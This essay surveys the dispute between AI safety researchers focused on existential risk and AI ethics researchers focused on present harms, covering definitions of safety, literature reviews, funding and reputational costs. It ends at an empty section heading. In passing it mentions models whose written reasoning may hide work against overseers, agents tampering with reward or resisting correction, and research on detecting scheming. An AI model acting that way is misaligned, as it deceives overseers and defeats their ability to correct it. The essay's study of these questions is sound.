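# Who Decides Which AI Risks Are Studied: Limits on Research and the Dispute over Existential Risk and Present Harms

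## Two research communities and the kinds of limit in dispute

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers deserve study. Some concentrate on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others concentrate on present harms, the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and misinformation. The two groups disagree about how likely and how grave each danger is, and people on each side accuse the other of treating their subject as unfit for serious research. Funders, companies and governments also influence what anyone can study.

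The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), defined an existential outcome as one that would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently or drastically reduce its potential. The definition therefore covers a future in which people survive but have lost control of their affairs to machines.

One question for researchers concerned with existential risk is whether the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers faithfully records how it reached the answer. Overseers may hope to catch a system working against them by reading that text, but this won't work if the text doesn't match the underlying computation. Researchers concerned with present harms ask what recourse people have after an automated system turns down their loan application, such as what they could change to get a different answer and to whom they could appeal.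 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found that concern about unfaithful reasoning belongs mostly to the field called AI safety, and concern about recourse mostly to AI ethics.

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm. Taken literally, that definition includes the loan system too, and researchers dispute whether the field is chiefly about catastrophe. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. The quantum-computing researcher Scott Aaronson took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. He admitted that until recently he had thought the two terms were nearly synonymous, and that he had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks the remark is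 exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

### Separate origins, separate outlets

AI ethics grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that it gathered pace once deployed systems began to produce harms that researchers could document. Its sources include critical theory, research on algorithmic bias, and science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology are made. The field's two main annual conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 1,775 papers in the two conferences' proceedings up to July 2025.

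AI safety began further from the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote about machines that improve themselves beyond human control. (Transformer is a publication on AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much AI safety research.) Bostrom brought the subject into philosophy with a 2003 paper about a machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. By then the field's core technical problem was alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Its social base was effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of resources. *Field building and the epistemic culture of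 AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the field's ideas spread through papers, career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions.

No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled their body of safety papers by starting with an existing peer-reviewed collection and adding papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, which are posted before peer review. Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, partly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviewers decide what appears at FAccT, while would-be members of the Alignment Forum must earn the trust of existing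 members, and the moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient.

### 2023 and the picture of two camps

The dispute became public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

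The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, answered the March letter within days. In their reply, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR (2023)), they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they argued that it steered attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the ongoing harms, including worker exploitation, mass data theft and the concentration of power. They blamed this focus on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Their claim that the letter addressed no ongoing harms is somewhat too strong. Its writers asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, called for liability for harm caused by AI, and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in their first note. But they did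 not mention exploited workers or stolen data, and they presented most of the damage as still to come.

Exchanges like this one make researchers look more neatly divided into two camps than they are. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotype of each camp and disputes both. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about social harms, locates their root in society and thinks the technology is overhyped, while the stereotypical safety researcher cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype. The paper then lists questions on which opinion does not divide so neatly, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous. Someone who expects very capable systems soon but still regards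 corporate power as the main threat fits neither stereotype. The same is true of the open-source developers, security specialists, regulators and enthusiasts for faster development who also take part in the debate. Those who take uncontrollable AI seriously include people on both the political left and right, as do those who do not.

The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", make matters worse. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that failures to control AI may do serious harm within a decade. "Near-term" can also belittle the people it describes by implying that they are short-sighted. Häggström, from the safety side, also wants to drop these terms, because many forecasts of decisive AI breakthroughs have shortened from decades to less than ten years.

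Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel stems partly from real differences in how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control, and in what each side values. Safety research mainly reflects a concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research mainly reflects a concern for those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Bristow and colleagues worry about sorting, in which people adopt a whole package of opinions along with a group. As a field becomes more sorted, fewer of its members can credibly tell their own side that the other has a point.

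Their argument is about positions and doesn't count the people who hold them. Even if views vary in many ways, researchers may still choose their co-authors from one of two communities. Roytburg and Miller found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) that over 80% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, a pattern they call a schism.

Bender had objected to that word more than two years earlier, in a July 2023 post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism splits a body that was once whole, and Bender argues that AI ethics and AI safety never formed one. Their origins support this, since the founders came from different disciplines and, as Bristow and colleagues note, many members of the two communities have never had any substantial dealings with one another. The communities may still have something in common now,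 and Bristow and colleagues call them overlapping. The choice of word affects the remedy, because one might ask the parties to a schism to reunite, but two fields with separate histories have no earlier union to restore. Bristow and colleagues also cite Bender's post for the claims that concern about extinction caused by AI has its roots in eugenics and that elites dwell on extinction because lesser harms from AI are unlikely to reach them. Someone who accepts those claims has a reason not to listen to AI safety researchers, whatever the history of the two fields.

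### Priorities and limits

Three claims recur in the dispute, and they need different kinds of support. The first is that some communities prescribe which risks their members may discuss. This is a factual claim that needs evidence of rules, refusals or penalties. The second is that researchers should be free to study whatever they judge needed. This is a normative claim, and whether it is right doesn't depend on whether anyone is currently restricted. The third is that the outcome of the dispute changes research agendas and academic standing. Johnson (2026) makes a broader version of this claim in *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that the division now affects research funding, access to the latest models and government policy.

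Much of what is taken for restriction in these arguments is only a judgement about priorities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Häggström quotes, considers the replacement of humanity by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but says in the same sentence that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. He ranks the two but leaves researchers free to work on either. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety similarly said that it is crucial to address the harms people already feel.

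The editors of *Nature* went further in June 2023 with an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). They were asking people to stop discussing a subject. Häggström expected to find such requests on both sides but found them overwhelmingly among AI ethicists, though this finding rests on one safety-leaning author's reading of the literature. An editorial cannot stop anyone from working, but a ranking or a request for silence limits research when the person behind it controls something researchers need, or when enough colleagues act on it.

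The simplest limit is a prohibition, where someone with authority over researchers, such as an employer or a government, forbids them to pursue or publish a piece of work. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should start. If that account is right, a prohibition can also stop work that nobody submitted for approval. The account comes from a single anonymous source, so it doesn't show how common this is.

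Researchers who are refused money or access can't do work that they are formally free to do. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have had little interest in alignment research, so most safety organisations depend on donors who already worry about advanced AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers believe they must join a company to study the newest models. Such limits can restrict methods as well as topics. In a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers by Bo and colleagues, the main obstacles to studies with human subjects were shortages of time, funding and participants. Every funder turns down some work, and how much a refusal restricts research depends on how many other funders there are and how much their views differ.

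A social penalty is a loss of standing, such as lost respect, invitations or jobs. Until quite recently, Krueger said, most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Bristow and colleagues record complaints from both sides. Safety researchers object to being punished socially and professionally for concerns they raised in good faith, and some researchers who drew attention to algorithmic harms suffered professionally, often at the hands of companies. The Center for AI Safety said it kept its statement short partly because it can be difficult to voice worries about the most severe risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as *ARCHES* (2020), had already proposed paying attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying what they think, and warned that too many false alarms could make the subject itself disreputable.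 Social penalties are hard to count because there is no rejected paper to show that a researcher kept quiet.

Finally, a definition can leave a risk out even where nobody forbids, defunds or mocks work on it. If "safety" means only the prevention of extinction, a biased policing system is not a safety problem, even when it leads officers to arrest the wrong people. A safety conference can then reject a paper on that system as off-topic, and a safety fund can reject a grant application for the same reason, without anyone judging the work unimportant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this boundary work, meaning a research community's efforts to mark some questions or people as legitimate and others as not. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a definition that includes every harm AI systems cause, and find it in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk.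 The word "ethics" can exclude questions in the same way. People who use it only for bias and fairness leave out what the living owe to future generations, which moral philosophers also treat as an ethical question.

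## How definitions of AI safety include or exclude risks

Suppose a foundation offers grants for AI safety, and its call for proposals describes the field as preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. A researcher who studies errors in hospital software reads the call and doesn't apply. The foundation's reviewers see only proposals about catastrophe, and a few years later the projects they chose make up much of the published work on AI safety. University staff hiring in the field then read that work to decide what the job advertisement should ask for. The foundation's definition can therefore keep the hospital researcher out of both grants and jobs without anyone rejecting an application.

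Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's papers, and which researchers politicians consult as experts. These effects grow stronger once journals, funding bodies and university departments adopt the same boundaries.

A workshop at Stanford in November 2023 shows how a workshop's scope affects who is invited. Its subject was "sociotechnical" AI safety, the study of AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), the organisers brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency. The programme could therefore include both Nathan Lambert's talk on the weaknesses of training models with human feedback and Marie-Therese Png's on AI developers' reliance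 on cheap labour from the Global South, a topic that a workshop on loss of control would have had little reason to include.

Speaking to an audience, Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a result from technical safety research to argue for a wider field. He and Simon Zhuang had considered an agent who cares about several independent things but can include only some of them in the goal of an optimising system. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually leaves the agent arbitrarily badly off, because it improves the listed things at the expense of the unlisted ones. Hadfield-Menell then treated each thing as the interest of a different person. The mathematics stays the same, and anyone the designers leave out ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. Audience members replied that the conclusion might fail if the interests were not independent. The theorem is about whose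 interests a system's goal omits, so applying it to the membership of a research field also requires assuming that researchers inside the field will overlook the interests of people outside it.

Definitions can also determine when a company has to act. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, point out that these frameworks share a focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and such cases go to an independent ethics committee. Silva and Oduro argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that the frameworks determine which tests researchers build and that the tests influence which research gets funded.

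### The catastrophic conception and its rival

Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly criticise the catastrophic conception, the view that AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic or existential harm. They find it in introductions to the field and in organisations' descriptions of themselves. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, for example, defined safety research as work to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Many safety researchers would probably accept a broader definition, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the definition people profess from the one they use when deciding what counts as AI safety. Their examples show that some researchers use the narrow definition, but not how many.

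They propose instead the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as on machines that escape human control. It doesn't cover every moral question about AI, since some, such as whether a company has any legitimate authority over the people its system governs, aren't naturally questions about harm.

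In their view, a good definition should explain what the established research programmes have in common and help to reduce harm from AI. They think the catastrophic conception explains these programmes poorly, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text its developers trained it on, so a definition that puts these outputs in separate fields hides their common cause.

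To compare the effects on harm, they imagine two research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm of any kind each is likely to prevent, and the other counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. The second community automatically gives low priority to some useful projects and leaves out some people who know how to prevent harm. It also encourages a kind of gatekeeping. Two teams might run much the same experiment on a current model, but only one might claim that the result will carry over to more advanced systems. The truth of that claim has nothing to do with the quality of the experiment, and the team most likely to make it is the one already worried about catastrophe. A company could also profess concern for safety, meaning distant catastrophe, while resisting effective regulation.

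Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work against extinction would lose only its automatic priority under the broader definition. If it prevents more expected harm than any other work, a community that ranks projects by how much harm they prevent will still put it first. They suspect, however, that it does not prevent the most expected harm.

This answer assumes that a research community can rank projects by merit across very different kinds of harm, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. It also considers only the AI safety community. If a separate field already studies bias, the safety field can exclude bias without leaving it unstudied, and two specialised communities might prevent more harm than one broad community. The case for the Safety Conception is therefore strongest where the word "safety" brings money or political access that the neighbouring field can't get. Harding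 and Kirk-Giannini think it does, and mention the growing funding for AI safety and its leaders' influence on policymakers.

### A biased triage system

Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency might regularly place Black patients below white patients who are no sicker. Silva and Oduro cite a similar real case, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Finding and correcting the ranking error would count as AI safety research under the Safety Conception but not under the catastrophic conception, regardless of how many patients it harmed.

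The work might still be included if it had a different introduction. Suppose the designers had trained the software to predict what each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. A researcher could present this as a small example of a general problem, in which machines optimize a poor measure of what people want, and argue that the same problem could lead a far more capable system to cause a disaster. The experiments and the benefit to patients would be the same.

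Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that even their broad definition, the Safety Conception, excludes some research on recourse and accountability, because such research often has aims other than preventing harm. For example, a project on a hospital's software might aim to tell patients why the software ranked them low and how to challenge the ranking, or to secure justice for patients it had already harmed. A team working on that software could find that only part of its project counts as AI safety.

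In traditional safety engineering, as *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes it, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Biased triage software is a safety problem under this definition because patients who wait too long for treatment can die. A biased hiring system generally isn't. People who assign all research on bias to ethics are classifying problems by the type of fault rather than by the injury it causes, as a safety engineer would.

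### What a review of 383 papers can show

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also reject the catastrophic conception, but they begin from the published literature. Their *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is a systematic review, meaning that they set the search terms and exclusion rules before applying them to whole databases. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic work. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "train". This search found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting with 11 influential papers and branching out from them.

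They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, papers that did not clearly state a need for safe AI algorithms as part of their motivation, and papers too specific to one application to offer wider lessons. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. The next groups, from largest to smallest, cover poor monitoring of systems, mistakes in specifying what a system should do, weak control over its goals, unsafe trial and error by learning agents, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group covers undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own reward signal or resist correction, and includes some papers directly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) later wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that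 a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested ways of reducing a risk.

The review lists three drawbacks of tying AI safety to existential risk. It may exclude people who are committed to safe AI but approach it differently. The public may conclude that safety research is only about extreme scenarios. And people who doubt the predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general. These are claims about how people will react, so a count of papers can't confirm them. They could be true even if most papers had been about extinction.

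The selection rule could have produced much of the main finding. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, and one large cluster of terms in the review concerns standard classification methods, such as support vector machines and random forests. Someone who makes a classifier less sensitive to bad data may never have thought of the work as AI safety. The requirement about motivation removes some of these papers, but the reviewers had to judge what counted as a clear need. The databases also favour peer-reviewed work, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and may have missed important preprints.

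The same rule probably understates social harms. The search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "privacy", and a study of one hospital's triage software might have failed the test for wider lessons. The resulting picture of AI safety is broad mainly in its coverage of engineering problems.

Results change with the rule for which papers count as safety research. In a later comparison of safety and ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints from AI laboratories in the safety group and found words for catastrophic risk only in that group. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety. They used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 based on their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and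 catastrophe. Papers on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems.

Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva and Oduro found, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. They admit that research on race counts as ethics partly because of how the sorting rule is defined. The rule also affects these two figures, since it removes many papers on racial bias from the safety group before the count. The vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race is a better test, because the model recorded it separately from the sorting. Only 3 described the racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that toxic-language filters, which are a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English, but these papers also described the problem as one of ethics.

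Even under this narrow definition, only 28 papers were mainly about controlling AI systems that may be working against their overseers, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. Silva and Oduro understate the field's work on catastrophic risk by presenting these 28 papers as its total output. They put another 113 papers under scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, which many people work on because they fear losing control. Still, a very wide search and a very narrow definition both turned up few formally published papers that are openly about catastrophe. Neither result is much evidence of what researchers post on forums.

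Kasirzadeh concludes from the review that AI safety should be treated as the newest branch of the engineering discipline that made aircraft and nuclear plants safer. She answers the objection that present-day fixes won't work on a superintelligent system by arguing that aviation safety also grew by small steps, as engineers learned from failures. But engineers can learn from a failure only if they survive it, and people who fear extinction doubt that they would. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the engineering definition, because it would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, since neither uses an engineer's methods.

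### A name for work against extinction

Some researchers have the opposite complaint, that the word has become too broad. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, on the news site Semafor, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans, because they are different problems and it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly advised saying "deepfakes" if deepfakes are the concern.

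Albergotti also drew a comparison with the US agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm. Nobody asks it to police discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs or cut carbon emissions as well. He also feared that if "safety" covered the ethnic diversity of generated images, political hostility to that cause would spread to work on bioweapon risks. A later blog post by a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, gives this some support. It describes how the Trump administration and technology interests associated AI safety with "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction, though the writer isn't sure how well the tactic worked.

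Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people who work on AI bias have been scornful of extinction risk, and he suspected them of broadening every term for work against extinction in order to kill that work. The blog post gives a different history. Its writer, a member of the community that worries about extinction, recalls that "AI safety" came into use around 2015 to make the community's work respectable by including problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed that the definition had recently expanded. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British government had tried to narrow it.

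Fearnley and Habli start from the earlier use of "safety" in safety engineering and find that both sides have broadened its meaning. They call this concept creep, a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child and now includes single incidents and behavior in offices and online. "Safety" has spread in the same way to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder harms, such as low mood after long use of a chatbot. If they are right, neither camp can claim the original meaning, but it remains open which meaning is more useful now.

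They see both gains and losses in the broader definition. Developers in fields such as nuclear power write safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When more kinds of harm are under discussion, developers have to state which ones they have considered and why. But if any desirable property counts as safety, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make almost the same accusation against companies that use the narrow definition, so companies can apparently take advantage of either one.

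Andrew Critch and David Krueger had used a separate name, "existential safety", in their 2020 report *ARCHES* before Yudkowsky called for one. They considered only human extinction, because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it matters. They thought the AI systems of the time were too limited to pose that risk, but they connected it to present problems. A method that makes self-driving cars safer might help with far more powerful systems, or it might fail to carry over and give people a false sense of security. Fairness and accountability could also become matters of existential safety if AI comes to affect the whole world, much as badly governed institutions can endanger the public today. Critch and Krueger said that leaving out other social issues was no judgement on how much those issues matter.

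Other researchers took up the term "existential safety". Burden and colleagues (2023) use it in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* to mean preventing AI risks that are at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. With this term available, "AI safety" could cover every harm while work on preventing extinction kept its own label. According to the blog post, researchers popularised "existential safety" to resist the dilution of "AI safety", but people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety anyway.

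A new name would not satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, since they object to any separate discipline for existential risk. This objection seems to go too far. Their best arguments apply to a funder or conference that claims to cover all of AI safety but considers only catastrophe. A cancer charity does not wrong a heart surgeon by turning her down, because it never claimed to fund all of medicine, and the same seems true of a funder that says it covers only existential risk.

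### The sociotechnical definition

The best-known case for a broad definition is "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", which Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-organiser of the Stanford workshop, published in *Science* in 2023. They argued that companies use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They concluded, in a sentence that Fearnley and Habli quote, that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too". Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises their complaint that the prevailing technical agenda can't settle what accountability the public needs from AI companies or how to govern a technology that may transform society.

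The argument makes two separable claims, one about which harms count and one about how harm comes about. Lazar and Nelson have the stronger case on the second. Retraining the triage software might correct its rankings, but timely treatment also depends on whether nurses follow the rankings and whether the hospital checks the results. Catastrophe can also depend on more than the software. *ARCHES* lists unsafe races between developers and the economic displacement of humans among the conditions that could lead to extinction. A researcher who cares only about extinction therefore has good reason to study companies and governments as well as algorithms, and Yudkowsky said nothing to Semafor that counts against doing so.

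He objects to the longer list of harms, as do others. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained, in a comment that Fearnley and Habli quote, that the declaration from the British government's AI summit in November 2023 had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Democracy, fairness and protection from physical injury can conflict, and calling them all safety gives no guidance on how to resolve those conflicts.

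Even people who want more attention to present harms may have reason to hesitate about a broad definition of AI safety. On the day the summit opened, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society noted in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about harm, a government that adopts even the broadest definition of safety could prevent many harms without ever asking who should make the decisions.

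## How ridicule and career costs discouraged work on existential risk

Researchers may avoid a topic because colleagues would think less of them for studying it. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price was planning a research centre at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who feared that AI might escape human control. Price said some of the risks they wanted to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. Price recalls in *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024) that staff at another Cambridge centre worried that year that Tallinn's subject was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. Newspapers were ruder, running headlines about killer robots and a "Terminator centre" with pictures of red-eyed robot heads. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, collected these headlines.

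### The reputation trap

Price calls this situation a reputation trap. A topic has low standing, so researchers who care about their own standing avoid it. The few capable people who work on it produce little evidence. Other scientists take the lack of evidence as confirmation that the topic deserves its low standing, so researchers continue to avoid it. Anyone who suggests reconsidering the topic risks losing their own standing, and researchers who have lost theirs can't regain it by argument because respected colleagues don't read their work.

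The main example in Price (2022), *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that an experiment with palladium had given off more heat than chemistry could explain, and they concluded that nuclear reactions were taking place near room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed, and within about a year mainstream scientists were treating the subject as pseudoscience. But a failure to replicate is only a provisional result, so later experiments that claimed success should have attracted some interest. Price argues that scientists ignored them because they considered cold fusion pseudoscience, a judgment based on the failures in 1989. In 2021 a research agency of the US Department of Energy described a similar circle in funding, in which researchers couldn't get enough money to produce the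 convincing evidence they needed to get funded.

Price accepts that reputation traps are often useful because they keep a field stable and save its members from chasing every odd claim, and that far more fringe proposals have failed than have turned out to be right. He objects to them where a false negative, the wrongful dismissal of a true warning, would do great harm. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between emergency doctors, who treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

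One way to break the cycle is for a respected institution to back the topic. Price and his co-founders hoped that Cambridge's name would be a "reputational counterweight" for neglected risks. Google did something similar for cold fusion, spending $10 million from 2015 on research at several well-known institutions. In 2019 the teams reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of the effect Fleischmann and Pons had claimed, but the topic still became more respectable. Laboratories began to advertise their work on it, two European research consortia cited Google's interest when they announced their grants, and the US energy agency later awarded $10 million to several teams. Prestige can therefore get a topic investigated even if there is nothing to find.

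Price also wants scientists to stop using words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which express contempt for a person without answering the argument. Such words are common in the dispute over AI. An opinion piece in Scientific American, for example, called AI companies' research reports on existential risk "pseudoscientific".

Price's own example shows how hard it is to recognise a trap, because a true idea that nobody will examine looks much like a false one to outsiders. He had bet that two developers of cold fusion devices would succeed, but in 2019 three physicists ruled that neither had shown the effect to be more likely real than not. Some critics who thought cold fusion was not worth investigating came from the Silicon Valley rationalist community, which had long wanted other people to take AI risk seriously.

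### From the 2009 panel to conference small talk

AI risk had low standing among AI researchers well before Tallinn's lecture. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich and Oren Etzioni, who all later criticised how others discussed extinction.

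Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel's members were sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One subgroup suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood" of such outcomes and turning attention back to shorter-term problems. But the panel wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was.

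The panel left the subject open and even asked for some of the work that safety researchers now do. But the interim report gives no reasons for thinking the radical outcomes unlikely, and the subgroup proposed to reassure the public before anyone had done research that might have tested its view. Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later explained in the slides of a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. If he is right, progress in AI changed opinion more than any new argument about risk did.

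David Krueger saw some of this change as a student. He had entered the field largely because he feared human extinction, and in 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, in one of the world's leading groups for deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He recalls telling fellow students over drinks that a superhuman AI would probably consume the planet, and they looked at him as though he were mad. At first nearly everyone he raised the subject with mocked him or accused him of spreading fear. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, blamed such worries on too much science fiction. Bengio was then dismissive of the idea but willing to argue about it at length with a master's student. When Krueger objected on the group's mailing list, the discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

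Krueger says that by about 2016, polite indifference had replaced most of the mockery. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would call that cool and describe their own work on, say, computer vision. If he asked whether the danger worried them, they said they hadn't really thought about it. He felt they were humouring him as they would a cult member. The deep learning researchers around him gave little weight even to Stuart Russell's warnings, because they saw Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI.

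The best-known dismissal of the period came from Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Conn (2016) reports in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, that he compared worrying about the long-term dangers of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison contains a real argument, that nobody can usefully work on a problem so far ahead of its time, but the argument fails if the problem could take longer to solve than to arrive. Ng's line was also a good joke, so it was easy to repeat to a student considering work on the subject.

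Conn had watched all four White House symposia on AI that year and often heard researchers insist that the talks cover only short-term issues. When these researchers described their own work, they raised problems of control, transparency and bias, which she thought would also matter for more advanced systems.

Krueger's account is one person's testimony, written about a decade later. It is good evidence that researchers at an important laboratory ridiculed the subject, but it can't show how many students stayed silent or chose another topic as a result. Krueger kept going and became a professor, but the people most affected by ridicule may be those who never entered the field and so have no similar account to give. Price's evidence about cold fusion also consists mostly of particular episodes. Measuring the penalty would require comparing outcomes, perhaps by sending grant reviewers two versions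 of the same proposal, only one of which mentioned extinction. Neither Krueger nor Price offers such a comparison.

### Recasting the danger as accidents

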